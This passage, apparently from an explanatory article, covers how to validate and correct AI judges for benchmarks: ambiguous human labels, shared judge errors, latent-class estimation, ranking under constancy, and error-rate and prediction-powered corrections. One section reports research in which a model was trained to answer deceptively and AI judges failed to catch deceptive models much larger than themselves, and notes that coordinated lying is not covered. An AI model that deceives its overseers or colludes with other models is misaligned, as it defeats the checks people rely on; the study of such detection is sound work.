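Judge B scores higher on the usual agreement check, with or without a correction for chance. But judge A is the better choice if the benchmark's maker wants a pharmacist to review every answer that someone could reasonably call misleading, because it finds all 40 of those answers and judge B finds only ten.

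Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. They asked each model to give a single label and also to list every label that could reasonably apply. The models differed a lot in how they handled arguable items. When rating the fluency of summaries, for example, judges that answered "not fluent" also listed "fluent" between about 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

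The team then used several measures of agreement to choose judges for each task and tested how well those judges did in use, such as in deciding which outputs to filter out. Judges chosen by agreement with single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing full sets of reasonable labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported a gap of 34% for one toxicity task with five models.

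Both figures are worst cases, and the larger study relies on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second label. The existing datasets contained only the single label each person chose, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the other acceptable ones. They tried a range of rates based on how the AI judges behaved, and the loss grew as the assumed rate rose. Nobody knows where real raters fall in that range, and it probably varies between tasks.

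The remedies take fairly little work. A benchmark maker can tell raters how to resolve arguable cases, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every label they consider reasonable, although this may take longer. A maker who already has thousands of single labels can collect both a single label and a full set of reasonable labels for a small subset of items, then use that subset to estimate the full sets for the rest. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as having full sets for every item.

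### A procedure for validating a judge

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol of five checks, which cover chance, position bias, repeatability and performance on more than one benchmark. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer a much broader set of 45 questions on five cards, from who will use the scores to what harm a wrong one could do. They drew the questions from earlier research and have not tested whether the cards lead to better judges. The protocol barely covers what the labels mean, and the cards leave most of the statistics to the user, so the two complement each other. The following steps for the judge of drug advice draw on both, and on the edit tests.

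1. **Define the construct before choosing the judge.** "Could following this answer harm the patient?" is a better question than "Is this answer good?" People and the judge should get the same definition and the same scale. This often goes wrong, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found with SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies asked AI judges to score single summaries or compare pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and one gave no definition of fluency at all.

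2. **Run a pilot on ordinary and difficult answers.** A random sample shows how often the judge errs in normal use. Difficult cases, such as answers on which pharmacists disagree, reveal weaknesses sooner. The results should stay separate, because a mixture describes neither. The sample also needs enough bad answers. In the example with 100 answers and ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.60, so the judge could be useless or fairly good.

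3. **Have several people label each answer independently.** They should be able to mark an answer as arguable. Their agreement with one another gives a standard of comparison for the judge.

4. **Publish the full table of verdicts.** Readers can then work out both error rates, kappa or any other coefficient. For drug advice, accepting a dangerous answer is much worse than rejecting a safe one, and a single number hides that difference.

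5. **See how well surface features predict the labels.** If a program that counts words and bullet points does nearly as well as the judge, the labels can't show that the judge does anything more.

6. **Edit the answers in both directions.** Some edits should reverse the medical advice in a few words. Others should change only the style. People need to confirm that each edit has the intended effect.

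7. **Swap the positions and repeat the test.** Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, with caching switched off so that the software can't return a stored verdict. They also advise against calling a judge reliable on the strength of high repeatability until its position bias is known to be below ten points. That limit is generous, since a judge just under it could still give the first answer almost 60% of the wins between equally good answers.

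8. **Test the judge on a second set with a different kind of label.** If the first set records which answer people preferred, the second should record which one was correct.

9. **Test the final version on new labels.** Developers usually try several models and prompts during the pilot and keep the combination that agrees best with people. Part of its lead will be luck, as with the best of 27 versions on a leaderboard. Fresh labels remove that advantage.

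The maker should then report the model's exact version, the date, the prompt, the settings and the variants that did worse. Validation applies only to that combination of model version, prompt and settings, and only for that task. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize the common assumption that an earlier study has validated AI judges for every purpose. Companies can update a hosted model without telling its users, so a judge that passed may need another test months later.

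How much agreement is enough depends on how the judge's scores will be used. A judge that misses 5% of dangerous answers may be acceptable for comparing two early versions of a chatbot, but it would be a poor basis for telling patients that the chatbot is safe.

### What if the people are wrong?

Every step that compares the judge with human labels treats those labels as correct. Suppose there are two possible labels, the judge agrees with people on a share a of the items, people are wrong on a share h, and both are wrong on a share x. The judge is right when it agrees with a correct label (a − x) or disagrees with a wrong one (h − x), so

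judge's accuracy = a + h − 2x.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, and people are wrong on 10%. The judge could be right on every answer if it shares none of people's mistakes, or on only 80% if it shares them all. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone, because a shared mistake also counts as agreement.

When human labels are wrong often enough, very high agreement with them is a bad sign. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of the confidently written answers, while the online workers marked errors in only 2.2%. If the researchers' count was right, the workers were wrong about at least 22.4% of these answers. A judge that agreed with the workers on 98% of the answers could be right on at most about 80%. A perfect judge would agree with the workers on at most 77.6%, so a benchmark maker who chose the judge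 with the higher agreement would choose the less accurate one.

Adding more raters reduces errors of attention, but it doesn't help if most of them find the same wrong answer convincing. Kappa can't reveal these shared errors because it compares the judge with the labels, not with the facts. The same errors can affect the edit tests when people decide which edits change the correct verdict.

A benchmark maker can learn more by including some answers whose correct verdict doesn't depend on the raters. For the drug judge, a pharmacist could take sound answers based on the official leaflets and reverse the central advice in half of them. The raters and the judge would assess all the answers without knowing which ones she had changed. If the judge passes an answer that contradicts the leaflet, it has made a mistake, even if every rater passed it too. The answers also show how often the raters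 are wrong, at least about errors of this kind.

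## What can be learned about accuracy with no labels at all?

Sometimes a benchmark's maker has only the judges' verdicts, with no answer key, human labels or planted errors to check them against. Medicine has long had the same problem, because the people who fill in patients' records make mistakes and often nobody can check what the correct entry was. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from the records alone.

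Their method starts with a guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority's. It calculates how often each observer disagrees with that guess, gives more weight to those who rarely do, and revises the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The method works only if the observers' agreement is evidence of their accuracy, which depends on how their errors are related.

### What three judges reveal

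Suppose several AI judges pass or fail the same answers about drugs. Each judge is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and the judges' errors are independent. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of two judges, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Each bracket is 0 for a judge that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges aren't enough to find the accuracies, because they give only one equation with two unknowns. If they agree on 82% of answers, both could be 90% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 82% accurate.

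Adding a third judge gives three pairs, and therefore three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of answers, each product is 0.64, so each bracket is 0.8 and each judge is 90% accurate.

The judges needn't be equally accurate. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is the product of the two judges' values of 2p − 1, where p is a judge's accuracy. Multiplying the two products that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of judge 1's value. That value is therefore 0.8, which makes judge 1 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

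The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make judge 1 right only 10% of the time and the other two worse than chance. Ruling this out requires assuming that the judges do better than chance.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives similar formulas for three medical tests, with separate error rates for sick and healthy patients. It says the estimates are reasonable if the tests err independently but "clearly have no basis" otherwise.

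### The same agreement at 70% accuracy

Now suppose the judges share errors. Half of the answers are right and half cite a medical source, but the two halves only partly overlap. Passing every answer with a citation and failing the rest would be correct 75% of the time. Each judge in effect looks for a citation and correctly detects whether there is one 90% of the time, independently of the other judges.

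A judge is then right if it reads the cue correctly and the cue is right, or if it misreads the cue and the cue is wrong. This happens on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of answers. Two judges agree if both read the cue correctly or both misread it, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, the same as before.

| | Independent errors | Shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges agree | 82% | 82% |
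| All three judges agree | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97% | 74% |

If half of the answers are right in both cases, each pattern of passes and fails is as common in one case as in the other, so a million more answers wouldn't help to tell them apart. Adding judges of the same kind would bring the majority's accuracy close to 100% in the first case and 75% in the second. The three-judge formula returns 90% in both cases, but in the second this is the judges' accuracy at spotting citations.

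*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) reports the same problem with medical tests. When there are only a few tests, checking how well a statistical model fits the results may not reveal which tests share errors, and a wrong assumption about shared errors biases the estimated accuracy. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, knowing the true result in even a small share of cases largely solves this problem.

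When there are no true results, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing the assumption about how tests' errors are related on knowledge of how the tests work, since two tests that measure the same substance in the blood will probably fail on the same patients. For AI judges, the equivalent is knowing what data they were trained on, which few companies disclose. Goel and colleagues found evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes, which suggests that assuming judges' errors are independent is a poor default.

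Even so, in the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating a single imperfect test as the truth. A benchmark maker who combines several judges in this way may therefore improve on a single judge but still overestimate the judges' accuracy.

### Ranking models without measuring them

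Often a benchmark only has to rank models correctly, which is easier than measuring their accuracy. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when judges' scores are enough for this. They assumed an unlimited supply of questions, to remove the effect of chance, and "constancy", which means that a judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model.

Suppose a judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a model answers a share π of the questions correctly, then

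pass rate = f + π(t − f).

If a judge passes right answers at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f), the more accurate model has the higher pass rate. Even a poor judge that passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones ranks models correctly. It would pass 56% of answers from a model that is right 80% of the time and 50% from a model that is right half the time. Vossler and colleagues also proved that the order can be recovered when each judge treats its own answers differently from everyone else's, provided there are at least two judges and four candidates.

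So the judge can be inaccurate, but it has to be equally inaccurate for every model. A judge that accepts every wrong answer from a copy of itself but none from an unrelated model can rank the worse model first.

With three or more score levels, constancy is no longer enough. Suppose a judge scores drug advice as 1 (dangerous), 2 (safe but vague) or 3 (safe and useful). The last two columns give each model's true average, first if the judge is always right and then if it gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3.

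| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average if judge is right | Average if judge is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Model Y | 10% | 75% | 15% | 2.05 | 2.20 |

If the judge is harsh, model X deserved a 3 on 60% of its answers even though it received one on only 30%, which makes X better than Y rather than worse. The judge treats both models alike under either assumption, and the scores are the same, so they can't show which model is better. Vossler and colleagues proved that such cases exist no matter how many judges there are. Dawid and Skene's method can handle several score levels because it also assumes that judges' errors are independent, which Vossler and colleagues' proof does not.

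Many rankings are reliable in practice because the models differ widely. To identify these rankings, Vossler and colleagues recompute a ranking under a range of assumptions about the judges' quality and constancy. They tested this on 19 models with two deliberately weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and compared the results with answer keys. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, their 95% intervals contained the true rank of 89% of the models, while intervals from ordinary resampling contained only 56%. The method mainly corrected overconfidence and did not improve the order itself, whose correlation with the true ranking was 0.916, against 0.922.

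### Giving better judges more weight

A leaderboard with several judges usually counts their votes equally. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a weight γₖ for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers m to n) = 1 / (1 + e^(γₖ(ξₙ − ξₘ))).

If model m is stronger than model n by 1, a judge with a weight of 2 prefers m 88% of the time. A judge with a weight of 0.1 prefers m 52% of the time, little better than chance. A program estimates the weights and the models' strengths together, so erratic judges have less influence on the ranking. In simulations where judges differed in quality, counting them equally gave biased estimates of the models' strengths. More data made this worse by shrinking the confidence intervals around the wrong values.

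Xu and colleagues also compared their method with human votes from Chatbot Arena. With ten AI judges, the weighted ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.996, and the unweighted ranking at 0.970. They point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people at the time would have put it. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

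Another experiment used six weak judges and two strong ones. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was the method's own ranking from the full data, so the result shows that the method needs less data, but not that its ranking is correct.

Xu and colleagues warn that a judge's weight measures agreement with the ranking the program has learned from all the judges, not correctness. If nine judges prefer whichever answer is longer and a tenth knows the pharmacology, the program will treat the tenth judge's choices as noise and give that judge a low weight. The method assumes that judges err independently, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

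### Separating quality from shared bias

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to model the shared biases. They assume that several hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is the answer's quality, and the others are confounders, such as its length. Their program first separates direct links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel, then splits those patterns into factors.

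CARE still has to decide which factor is quality. By default it picks the strongest one, assuming that judges respond to quality more than to anything else they have in common. With the three judges who look for citations, the strongest factor is the citation, so CARE would label that as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is doubtful.

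CARE was tested on 12 datasets with existing labels, using 11 to 20 small judge models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, it had a lower error than every rival method. The largest reported improvement, 26.8% on a dataset called UltraFeedback, is relative to a majority vote. Compared with a simple average of the judges' scores, which is the more natural choice for numbers, the error fell by 9%.

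In the other six datasets, the judges classified or compared texts, and the better of CARE's two versions beat every rival on five of them. On one set of summaries it was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Dawid and Skene's method. But the two versions sometimes differ widely in accuracy. On a preference dataset called SHP, one was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, which was worse than a majority vote (63%) and every other method tested. Zhao and colleagues' theory favors the more successful version for data of this kind, but the other version did better on two of the six datasets, so a user without labels wouldn't know which one to trust.

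### Tests that expose a bad judge

Some of a judge's errors can be detected without labels. If two answers are identical, neither can be better, so any verdict except a tie is a mistake. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), named after the signal a light sensor gives off in complete darkness, tested two Qwen judges on 102 pairs of identical answers, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict one that encouraged ties. Both judges called every pair a tie under both prompts.

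The same judges also compared 102 pairs in which the better answer was labeled. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 82% of its judgments with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict prompt. The strict prompt mostly made it declare more ties, and it also chose the worse answer less often. Yet both prompts had passed the identical-answer test, which a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass.

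In a larger test of 485 questions, another Qwen judge was again perfect on identical answers. With the strict prompt, it chose the better answer in only 38% of its judgments about following precise instructions.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a more general test, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives less, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, although the test can't show which. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record.

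Such checks can find mistakes that no person could find directly. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, but in about 180 of 200,000 random positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move Leela itself had recommended.

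An AI judge contradicts itself if it passes one answer that says drugs A and B are safe four hours apart and another that says they are never safe together. But checking for contradictions can't catch a judge that has thoroughly learned the false four-hour claim, because its verdicts never conflict.

Passing a few random checks is also weak evidence of consistency. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many contradictions in the chess engine Leela by using a program to search for them as by checking at random.

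### Withholding a ranking

Benchmark designers can also decide beforehand which results they won't publish. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) do this in *ValueBlindBench* for AI agents that explain their investment decisions. Returns eventually show whether a decision was good, but they can take years and depend partly on luck. Chang and colleagues don't treat experts' judgments as ground truth either, because experts face the same delay and may reward a polished memo.

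Their protocol requires a minimum agreement among the judges, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes small differences in score less than large ones. If kappa is at least 0.4, the protocol allows a ranking. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, the protocol allows only a report that the judges didn't agree well enough, and if it is lower, the analysis stops. The protocol also tests whether the ranking holds when each judge is removed in turn.

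In a trial of the protocol, three judges scored 1,000 explanations of cryptocurrency trades by four models. Their overall agreement was 0.72, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked all four. The protocol allowed only the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, which held with every judge. The order of the other three models changed when Claude was removed from the panel of judges, and a fourth judge found almost no difference between two of them, so the result under the protocol was a tie. The models were not ranked on how well their explanations respected limits on cash and borrowing, because agreement on that criterion was only 0.20.

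The most revealing check used explanations whose quality was known in advance. Ordinary explanations averaged 4.35 on the five-point scale. Fifty that were long, confident and wrong averaged 1.44, but fifty that were short and correct averaged only 1.54. The whole panel marked down the short, correct explanations, so agreement among the judges couldn't have revealed the problem. Even Claude's first place therefore carries a qualification in the protocol.

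Chang and colleagues attribute the low scores of the fifty short explanations to a penalty on explanations under about 60 words, but their own data are evidence against this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary explanations were that short 84% of the time and GPT-5.5's 3% of the time, yet the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01. The fifty explanations probably lacked something else the rubric rewards. For example, their writers had to avoid hedging, and one of the six criteria is how well an explanation handles uncertainty.

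### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction doesn't ask a judge which answer is better. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports from people when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after it sees the source's. The source earns

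reward = log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 30% to 60%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The reward is zero if the answer leaves the estimate unchanged and negative if it lowers it. Each model serves as the source for every other model.

The idea is that an informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes, while an invented one usually doesn't. Qiu and colleagues build on a proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest and all the models share the same background beliefs. They show that this holds approximately for models with different background beliefs if the group is large and varied.

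The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions with answer keys, which they used only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

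A separate test compared how well the two methods could tell honest models from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

These results are impressive for such a weak expert, but the experiments tested easy cases. The lying models had been instructed to lie, and in the training experiment three of the four models that supplied answers were honest. The proof covers a model that lies on its own, not a group that coordinates its lies.

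An honest answer can also be wrong. If most of the models honestly but mistakenly answer that a four-hour gap makes drugs A and B safe, an answer that recommends the gap earns a high reward because it predicts the others' answers well.

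## How can a few verified answers correct many judged scores?

Judges who share an error will still agree with each other, but verified answers, such as drug advice that a pharmacist has checked against the official leaflets, can reveal the error. Checking every answer takes too long, so statisticians have developed ways to combine a few hundred verified answers with thousands of the judges' verdicts.

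### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Someone who knows t and f, the shares of right and wrong answers that a judge passes, can solve the earlier pass-rate formula for a system's true accuracy π:

π = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers about drugs from each of two chatbots, X and Y. It passes 95% of right answers from both, but it passes 40% of X's wrong answers and only 20% of Y's, perhaps because X's mistakes sound more convincing.

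| | Judged pass rate | Calculation | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 80% | (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) | 73% |
| Chatbot Y | 78% | (0.78 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) | 77% |

So Y is the more accurate chatbot, although the judge ranks X first. If the benchmark's maker had measured the judge's error rates only on X's answers and used them to correct both scores, Y's corrected accuracy would have been 69%, and X's false lead would have grown from 2 points to almost 4. A shared correction widens the gap between two systems but can never change their order, because it divides both scores by the same t − f. The maker therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each system.

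Judged scores can mislead even when the judge's error rates are the same for every system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its scores are too high for systems that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones, and a true difference of ten points appears as six.

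### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A corrected score is uncertain partly because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues use this formula for its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

Here p is the pass rate on n judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of verified wrong and right answers. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks the first term but not the other two. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the score, although the published version adjusts slightly for small samples.

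If the judge's error rates on chatbot X's answers are estimated from 200 verified answers, 140 right and 60 wrong, X's corrected accuracy is 73%, plus or minus 8 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 80%, plus or minus 0.8 points, an interval that is ten times narrower and excludes the true value. With 200 verified answers from Y as well, the interval for Y's lead over X runs from about −5 to 14 points. The correction shows that X's judged lead is no evidence that X is better, but it doesn't establish that Y is better, which would take almost 1,000 verified answers from each chatbot.

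Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 verified answers narrow the whole interval to less than ten points. But the judge in that case passes 30% of the system's answers, which is also the rate at which it passes wrong answers in general. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is short partly because accuracy can't go below zero. Most systems will need more verified answers for the same precision.

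The maker could also ignore the judge and count the right answers among the 200 verified ones. If those answers are a random sample of X's work, the count gives an interval of plus or minus 6 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's 8. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than simple counting. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and grades an unlimited number of them, the correction never does better when the judge's accuracy is below 85%. At 90%, it does better only for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

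They then tested seven AI judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat counting the votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Fourteen judges that missed the same mistakes

Error-rate correction would save far more work if a benchmark maker could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models commented on the programs and then judged all the comments as valid or invalid. Experts had checked the comments from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

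Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, only about 4% would have been missed by all 14. The judges evidently shared many errors, and no vote among them could have caught the comments they all missed.

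A majority vote misjudged one model's share of valid comments by 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and the largest error fell to 4.8 points after the team repaired many of them. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The team needed the experts' labels to learn that four was the best threshold.

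Their other method applies the pass-rate formula to every combination of judge and system. With 14 of each, there are 196 pass rates and only 42 unknowns: one accuracy per system and two error rates per judge. A program searches for values that fit all the pass rates and stay close to what the experts found. Without any expert labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. When the program was given expert labels for five systems, its estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

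Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement over the best vote, but they compare an average error of 1.2 points with a largest error of 2.8. The six systems were also very similar. Five had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments, and the sixth had 86.5%. Guessing that each system matched the average of the other five, without using a judge, would give an average error of only 2.3 points. The method does better than that guess, but such similar systems are an easy test of its main assumption, that a judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next.

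### When the tested system changes

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption on 35 coding agents that used the same basic software, mostly with different models. The agents had tried to fix 250 real software problems, and tests had recorded which fixes worked. Three AI judges then read the fixes without running them. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% of those from another. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of them, depending on the agent.

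The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents. When Li compared failures on the same problems, the correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' acceptance of its failures averaged 0.82. A strong agent's failed fix probably looks more like a working one. Some of the failures may also have been correct fixes that the tests wrongly rejected, but Li treats the test results as the standard.

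Li also looked at 20 pairs in which one agent was an updated version of the other. Without correction, the judged difference between the two versions was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points. The error grew so much because the correction divides by t − f. Gemini typically accepted about 90% of working fixes and 66% of failed ones, so t − f was about 0.25, and dividing by it multiplied any change in the judge's behavior by about four.

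Uncorrected scores also showed improvements that the tests did not. A high-effort setup of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a test pass rate 0.4 points lower than the previous setup, yet scores from two of the judges showed statistically significant improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across all 20 pairs, though, no judge's scores moved significantly in one direction when the test results moved significantly in the other.

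Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a shared correction can show the wrong model ahead with high confidence. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (t − f was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

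| Correction | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. When t − f is close to zero, the judge's verdicts carry almost no information about which answers are right, and the correction can't add that information.

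Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judged comparison report t, f and t − f for each system, all with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. A clear difference in t − f between two systems is a reason not to use the same correction for both, but a shared correction can mislead even when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the two models' values of t − f didn't differ significantly and Gemma was truly ahead by 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

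Corrections can also fail on a new part of the same test. *GAUGE* (2026) covers agents that talk to simulated users. Reweighting those users to match human data raised one measure of the scores' validity, a correlation, from 0.71 to 0.80. When the researchers tested the correction on a held-out group of the data, the correlation was only 0.68.

Letting the judge's error rates vary between kinds of output is a partial remedy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that can do this and that includes the error rates in the estimate from the start. A new system may still make kinds of mistakes that none of the verified answers contained.

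### Prediction-powered inference

If the maker has to verify some answers from every system anyway, there is usually a better way to use them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't need the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average verdict on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between truth and verdict on a verified random sample:

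estimate = average verdict on the large set + average of (truth − verdict) on the verified sample.

Truth and verdict are both 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the judge again passes 80% of 10,000 answers from chatbot X, and a pharmacist verifies another 200 drawn at random from the same source:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 133 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 36 |

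The judge passed 157 of these answers but only 140 were right, so the average difference is −17/200, or −8.5 points. The estimate is 80 − 8.5 = 71.5%. The verified sample alone would have given 70%. The estimate is higher because the judge passed 80% of the large set but only 78.5% of the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of wrong answers than the large set.

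The variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(verdict)/N + Var(truth − verdict)/n,

where N is the size of the large set and n is the size of the verified sample. With 10,000 judged answers, the first part is negligible. The second is 0.148/200, whereas simple counting has a variance of Var(truth)/n, or 0.21/200. The 95% interval is therefore plus or minus 5.4 points instead of 6.4. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 280 verified answers.

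The method saves labels when the difference between truth and verdict varies less than truth does. If a system is right 70% of the time, the variance of truth is 0.21, so a judge wrong on a fifth of the answers still helps. If a system is right 95% of the time, the variance is 0.0475, and a judge helps only if it is wrong on less than about 5% of the answers.

A worse judge makes the interval wider than simple counting would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

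estimate = average truth on the verified sample + λ × (average verdict on the large set − average verdict on the verified sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The program picks the value that minimizes the variance of the estimate. For chatbot X this is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 71% plus or minus 5 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 320 verified answers without the judge, though only 200 were verified.

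Error-rate correction gave an interval of plus or minus 8 points from the same 200 answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than error-rate correction when the verdicts are yes-or-no and the samples are large.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer error-rate correction, because prediction-powered inference gives wrong results if the verified answers aren't typical of the system's work. Suppose the pharmacist verifies 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, chosen to study the judge's mistakes. The judge fails 5 of the right answers and passes 40 of the wrong ones, so the average difference is −17.5 points and prediction-powered inference gives 62.5%, about ten points too low. Error-rate correction still gives 73%, since it doesn't depend on the proportion of right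 answers in the verified set.

Each method is reliable when its assumption holds. A benchmark maker can draw a random sample, but can't ensure that a judge's error rates will stay the same for a new system. Given Li's results, prediction-powered inference on a fresh sample from each system is the safer default.

Even so, little improvement is possible with a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted version correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. An unlucky set of verified answers could explain the error, since a second judge gave almost the same estimate.

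Judged scores also help less when comparing two systems than when scoring one. In Li's study of coding agents, with 80 verified tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions of an agent by only 5%. Verifying about nine more tasks would have narrowed it as much. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on largely the same tasks, so the judge has fewer differences to detect.

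### At most half the labels

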